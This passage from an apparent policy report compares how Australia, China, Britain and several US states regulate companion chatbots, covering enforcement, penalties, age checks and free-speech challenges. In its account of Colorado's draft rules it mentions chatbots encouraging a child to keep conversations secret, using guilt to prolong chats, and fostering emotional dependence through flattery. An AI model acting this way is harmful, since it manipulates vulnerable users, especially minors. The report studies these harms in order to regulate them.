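Australia made general rules without waiting for a domestic scandal. In September 2025 its online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registered industry codes covering companion chatbots, which took effect in March 2026. Services that could expose children to sexual conversations or material encouraging suicide, self-harm or disordered eating must prevent minors from accessing it, using age checks if necessary. The codes apply to services that Australians can use, wherever the operator is based, and a breach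 can carry a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, had warned of reports that children as young as ten were spending hours a day with AI companions. But the industry had begun drafting the codes in 2024 under an existing online-safety law, mainly to limit children's access to pornography and other harmful material. Like California's motor-vehicle department after the Cruise crash, the regulator already had the power to make rules and could add a new product to work already under way.

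China regulates "human-like" interactive AI as a category. Its internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 and the final version in April 2026, effective 15 July 2026. The draft applied to any company's services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users in China. No particular incident in China is known to have prompted the draft.

Parts of the Chinese draft went well beyond American law. If a user explicitly threatened suicide, a human employee would have had to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Users would also have received a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. A human can judge a crisis better than a language model, but intervening this way requires the company to monitor intimate conversations, and the same draft banned content that endangered national security. Rules like these can protect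 users across the industry while also extending state control over what people discuss in private.

In Britain, particular incidents influenced how officials applied an existing general law. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023 with social networks and search engines mainly in mind. In November 2024, two weeks after Garcia sued, Ofcom published an open letter explaining when the Act covers chatbots. It referred to the death of an American teenager and to user-made chatbots that imitated two dead British girls, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Both the imitations and Garcia's case involved Character.AI, but Ofcom addressed the letter to all online services.

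Ofcom could only explain the law, and the Online Safety Act did not cover some chatbots that people use one-on-one. After the scandal over Grok's images, the British government said in February 2026 that it would make every chatbot provider comply with the Act's duties on illegal content. Encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain, so the change could cover the most serious replies that the American families describe. It would do less about months of flattery and emotional dependence, because neither is illegal.

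## Whether the new rules are enforced

By 5 December 2026, New York's first companion law had been in force for thirteen months and California's SB 243 for eleven. The statutes impose duties on operators, but proof of enforcement would be a penalty, court order or settlement under them, or at least a formal accusation. To find out whether a law changed chatbots, researchers would have to run the same tests before and after it took effect, preferably in a state with the law and in one without it, because companies also change their products for other reasons. Character.AI, for example, closed open-ended chat to minors five weeks before SB 243's duties began, while several families were suing it.

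### Enforcement up to December 2026

No penalty, private suit or letter accusing a company of a violation under either law appears to have become public by 5 December 2026. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, said when her state's law took effect that she would not hesitate to hold companies to account for unsafe AI products, according to the public radio station WSHU (2025). *New York Attorney General Enforcement and Policy Update* (2026), a review of her office's notable actions by the law firm Gibson Dunn, lists none under the companion law. But the review came out in April and mostly covers 2025, and the law was in force for only eight weeks of that year. Attorneys general also tend to keep investigations confidential until they sue or settle, so the lack of public action is weak evidence that nobody is enforcing the law.

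California officials cannot seek civil penalties under SB 243, according to Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots*, so enforcement depends on injured people suing. The conversations in Garcia's case, the Raines' case and most of the other early lawsuits took place before the law applied. A family suing over a more recent death could add a claim under SB 243, but it can already seek damages for negligence, so the main benefit might be recovering its legal fees.

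States are suing under older laws. Kentucky's case against Character.AI rests mainly on consumer-protection and privacy statutes, according to Bloomberg Government. Of the nine states suing OpenAI, only Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have companion-chatbot laws, and none takes effect until 2027.

A general rule applies to every operator, but officials and families enforce it against one company at a time. They will probably start with well-known companies that can pay. The operator of an obscure app may therefore have much less reason to comply than OpenAI does.

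### What outside tests found

Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026), in *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, studied 30 companion apps in December 2025, a month after New York's law took effect. They chose the ten most-reviewed apps, ten at random from the rest of the top 10%, and ten from the remaining 90%. A researcher signed up for each app, held a short scripted chat and tried to delete the account.

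The researcher saw a notice about AI on only 14 of the 30 apps, and it stayed visible throughout the chat on two of those. Seven of the 14 were among the ten most-reviewed apps, and three were in the least-reviewed group. Five of the 24 apps with an adult rating never asked the user's age, and none of those five was among the ten most-reviewed. This fits the idea that well-known companies take more care, though the groups are small.

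New York requires a notice at the start of each session, so its absence from 16 apps suggests that they may have broken the law, but an operator could show the notice only to users in New York. The nine-message script was much too short to trigger a three-hour reminder. For ethical reasons, it also did not mention suicide, so the study did not test crisis referrals.

The script included a message saying the user was depressed, and no app responded with a support notice of its own. Neither law clearly requires one. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) criticises both laws for covering only expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, which means an app could comply fully and still miss distress that emerges indirectly over many messages.

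Liao and colleagues tested crisis conversations in mid-2026, when both laws were in force. They found crisis-referral coverage of 5.4% for companion apps, compared with 82.9% for general-purpose assistants. Such a low figure for Character.AI and Replika, which both have American users, is hard to reconcile with laws that forbid companion apps to operate without a referral protocol. But the simulated users were Singaporean, and the apps may respond differently in the United States. Repeating the test with accounts in New York and California would settle that question fairly cheaply.

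One study provides a baseline from before the laws. Ryan Brewster, a doctor at a Boston hospital, and colleagues published it in October 2025, and HealthDay summarised it in *Companion chatbots have fewer safeguards for teens than general assistant chatbots* (2025). Of the 25 chatbots studied, nine had age verification. All the general-purpose assistants had a content policy on self-harm, but only seven of the 15 companion platforms did.

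### Who can sue, and for how much

New York's attorney general can seek a court order and up to $15,000 a day for a violation. Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* notes that the law does not expressly let anyone else sue. In California, people injured by violations of SB 243 can claim at least $1,000 per violation. Public prosecutors will be able to enforce the state's second law, most of which applies from July 2027.

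Thirty days at New York's maximum penalty comes to $450,000. In California, 10,000 users with one violation each could claim $10 million. Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group, cites an estimate by the analytics firm Appfigures that 337 companion products would bring in more than $120 million by the end of 2025. That averages about $356,000 each, less than either sum. A few popular apps probably earn most of the money, so a typical small app would earn less than the average. Meta, by contrast, had revenue of about $164.5 billion in 2024.

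| Possible liability | Compared with the average companion app's revenue | Compared with Meta's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $450,000 in New York | About 15 months | About a minute and a half |
| $10 million in California | About 28 years | About half an hour |

New York's penalty could close a small app but would have little effect on Meta. A full year of fines at the maximum rate would total about $5.5 million, less than Character.AI was losing every month before its bankruptcy. A court order to change a product could cost a large developer far more than the fine.

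Both totals depend on how courts count violations. In New York, an app with no suicide protocol and no AI notice might owe $15,000 or $30,000 a day. The California total assumes that all 10,000 users can prove an injury. If only ten could, the minimum award would fall to $10,000. If a court instead counted each conversation without a required notice as a violation, and each of the 10,000 users had 20 of them, the total would be $200 million. Arbitration clauses like Character.AI's could also stop users from bringing their claims together. Colorado may face a similar question about how to count violations, since Digital Watch's *Colorado targets AI chatbot safety* describes a proposed fine of up to $1,000 per "occurrence".

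### Colorado's draft rules

Several state laws require "reasonable measures" without explaining how much is enough. On 11 August 2026, Colorado's attorney general proposed rules to clarify this in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). Tobey and colleagues think the final rules could influence regulators and courts elsewhere, because the other states with companion laws have no comparable guidance. The rules may change after a public hearing, which the department scheduled for 26 October in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Under the draft, they would take effect on 1 January 2027.

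Officials would consider whether an operator had regularly tested its safeguards in realistic scenarios involving minors, repeated the tests after updating the model and promptly fixed any weaknesses. Tests for emotional dependence would cover behaviour such as the model encouraging a child to keep conversations secret or using guilt to prolong a chat.

When judging measures against sexual content, officials would also ask whether other companies already use comparable safeguards. A filter that one company introduced after a lawsuit could then count against a rival that had none. One company's response would therefore have some effect across the industry, at least in Colorado. If no safeguard worked well enough, the options would include not offering the chatbot.

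Colorado's draft also improves on California's annual reports, which must describe an operator's protocols but need to include only one figure, the number of crisis referrals. A Colorado operator would also have to report the total number of conversations and the share of referrals that followed a genuine sign of suicide or self-harm risk. These figures could still make a poor system look good. Suppose 10,000 conversations involve a genuine risk, and a chatbot makes 1,000 referrals, 950 of them justified. Its operator could report that 95% of referrals were justified, even though the chatbot missed 9,050 conversations that needed one. The draft would require operators to explain how they find and measure such failures, but would let them choose their own metrics.

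Identifying a genuine risk is difficult. The draft calls for a scientifically validated method and gives examples such as the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale. Such tools usually rely on asking a patient set questions, but an operator would often have to judge whatever the user wrote. Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* reports no known scalable, highly accurate method for predicting self-harm outside strictly clinical settings. Operators of two equally good chatbots could therefore report different accuracy because they used different methods.

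Under Colorado's draft chatbot rules, the attorney general could demand records or a demonstration to verify a report, and the operator would have 30 days to comply. The rules do not require an outside audit. California's second law requires one but keeps the results confidential.

A useful audit would combine product tests with access to company records. An auditor could create accounts for users of different ages, run the same conversations every few months and check whether the notices and referrals appeared. The auditor could then look for missed cases in a sample of real conversations, with names removed, and compare the findings with the operator's report. A published summary would let parents compare companies and researchers question the results. JCOTS's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), from a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, also favours independent public oversight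 and a review of each law's effects after enactment.

Colorado's draft requires a report on the whole of 2027 by 1 July 2027, the same deadline as California's. This is presumably a mistake, since half the year will remain.

### The free-speech objection

Companion-chatbot laws raise constitutional problems because they make companies publish notices and restrict what a chatbot may write. In July, NetChoice (2026), a trade group for internet companies, told Colorado's attorney general that the state should adopt objective safety criteria and age-estimation methods that protect privacy and free expression.

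As of 5 December 2026, apparently no court had ruled on whether a companion-chatbot law is constitutional. In a close parallel, NetChoice is challenging a California law that will require mental-health warnings on social media. The group argues that the state cannot force a service to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. If it wins, chatbot companies could use the same argument against SB 243's warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

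States can reply that since 1985 the Supreme Court has generally let them require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services. A notice that a chatbot is not human fits that description well, but a warning about its suitability for children is easier to dispute. According to Morrison Foerster, New York's notice must also say that the program cannot feel human emotions, a claim that is likewise easier to dispute.

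The limits on content are harder to defend. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, and a company could compare simulated romance or flattery to those games. The states' best answer is that they are regulating a product's design, the distinction Judge Conway used in Garcia's case. But it is hard to regulate flattery without regulating words. Rules on sexual content are safer, because the Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornographic websites in 2025. That decision offers less support for checking everyone's age before an ordinary conversation.

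If these arguments reach court, notices and crisis referrals seem more likely to survive than limits on a chatbot's emotional behavior. A judge might also block a law only for members of the group that sued, so large companies could escape a rule that still applied to small ones.

Companies might also invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for their users' posts. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* notes that, by October 2025, no court had decided whether the law also covers AI-generated text. A broad ruling in the companies' favour could defeat many claims under state chatbot laws.

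### Unreliable age checks and apps that ignore the rules

Protections for children depend on identifying which users are children. California's second law relies mostly on an age signal. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that this signal starts with the age a phone's software collects when someone sets up an account. A child using a parent's old phone could therefore appear to be an adult. Websites may not receive the signal at all. For them, California's proposed regulations would allow facial age estimation or government identification, but not a user's own statement of age.

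Any age check will make mistakes. Suppose a chatbot has ten million users, one million of them minors, and its check correctly recognises 90% of minors and 95% of adults. It would treat 100,000 minors as adults and 450,000 adults as minors. A stricter check would usually miss fewer minors but misclassify more adults. Colorado's draft takes a cautious approach and would not let an operator treat an inconclusive result as proof that a user is an adult.

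Mistakes in age checks matter most when an operator bans minors, because California exempts such operators from nearly all the second law's duties towards children. A 15-year-old who passes the check gets the adult chatbot without time limits or parental controls.

Teenagers turned away by a careful operator can also try another app. Brigham and colleagues found 489 companion apps in Apple's and Google's stores. They had collected 881 search results in October 2025, and 31 of these had disappeared from the stores before the researchers finished classifying them. According to Public Citizen, more than a third of the 337 products Appfigures counted were released in 2025. A state would struggle to collect a penalty from a foreign developer that can close one app and release another under a new name.

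Apple and Google could remove apps that ignore the laws, and a state could pressure two companies more easily than hundreds. Removing apps would not affect chatbots on websites. Someone with a powerful enough computer can also download a language model and run it at home, with no operator for a state to sue.

It is uncertain how many teenagers would switch to rival apps. Researchers could estimate the number by checking whether teenagers' downloads of those apps rose in the weeks after Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors in November 2025. Apple and Google hold much of the necessary data.
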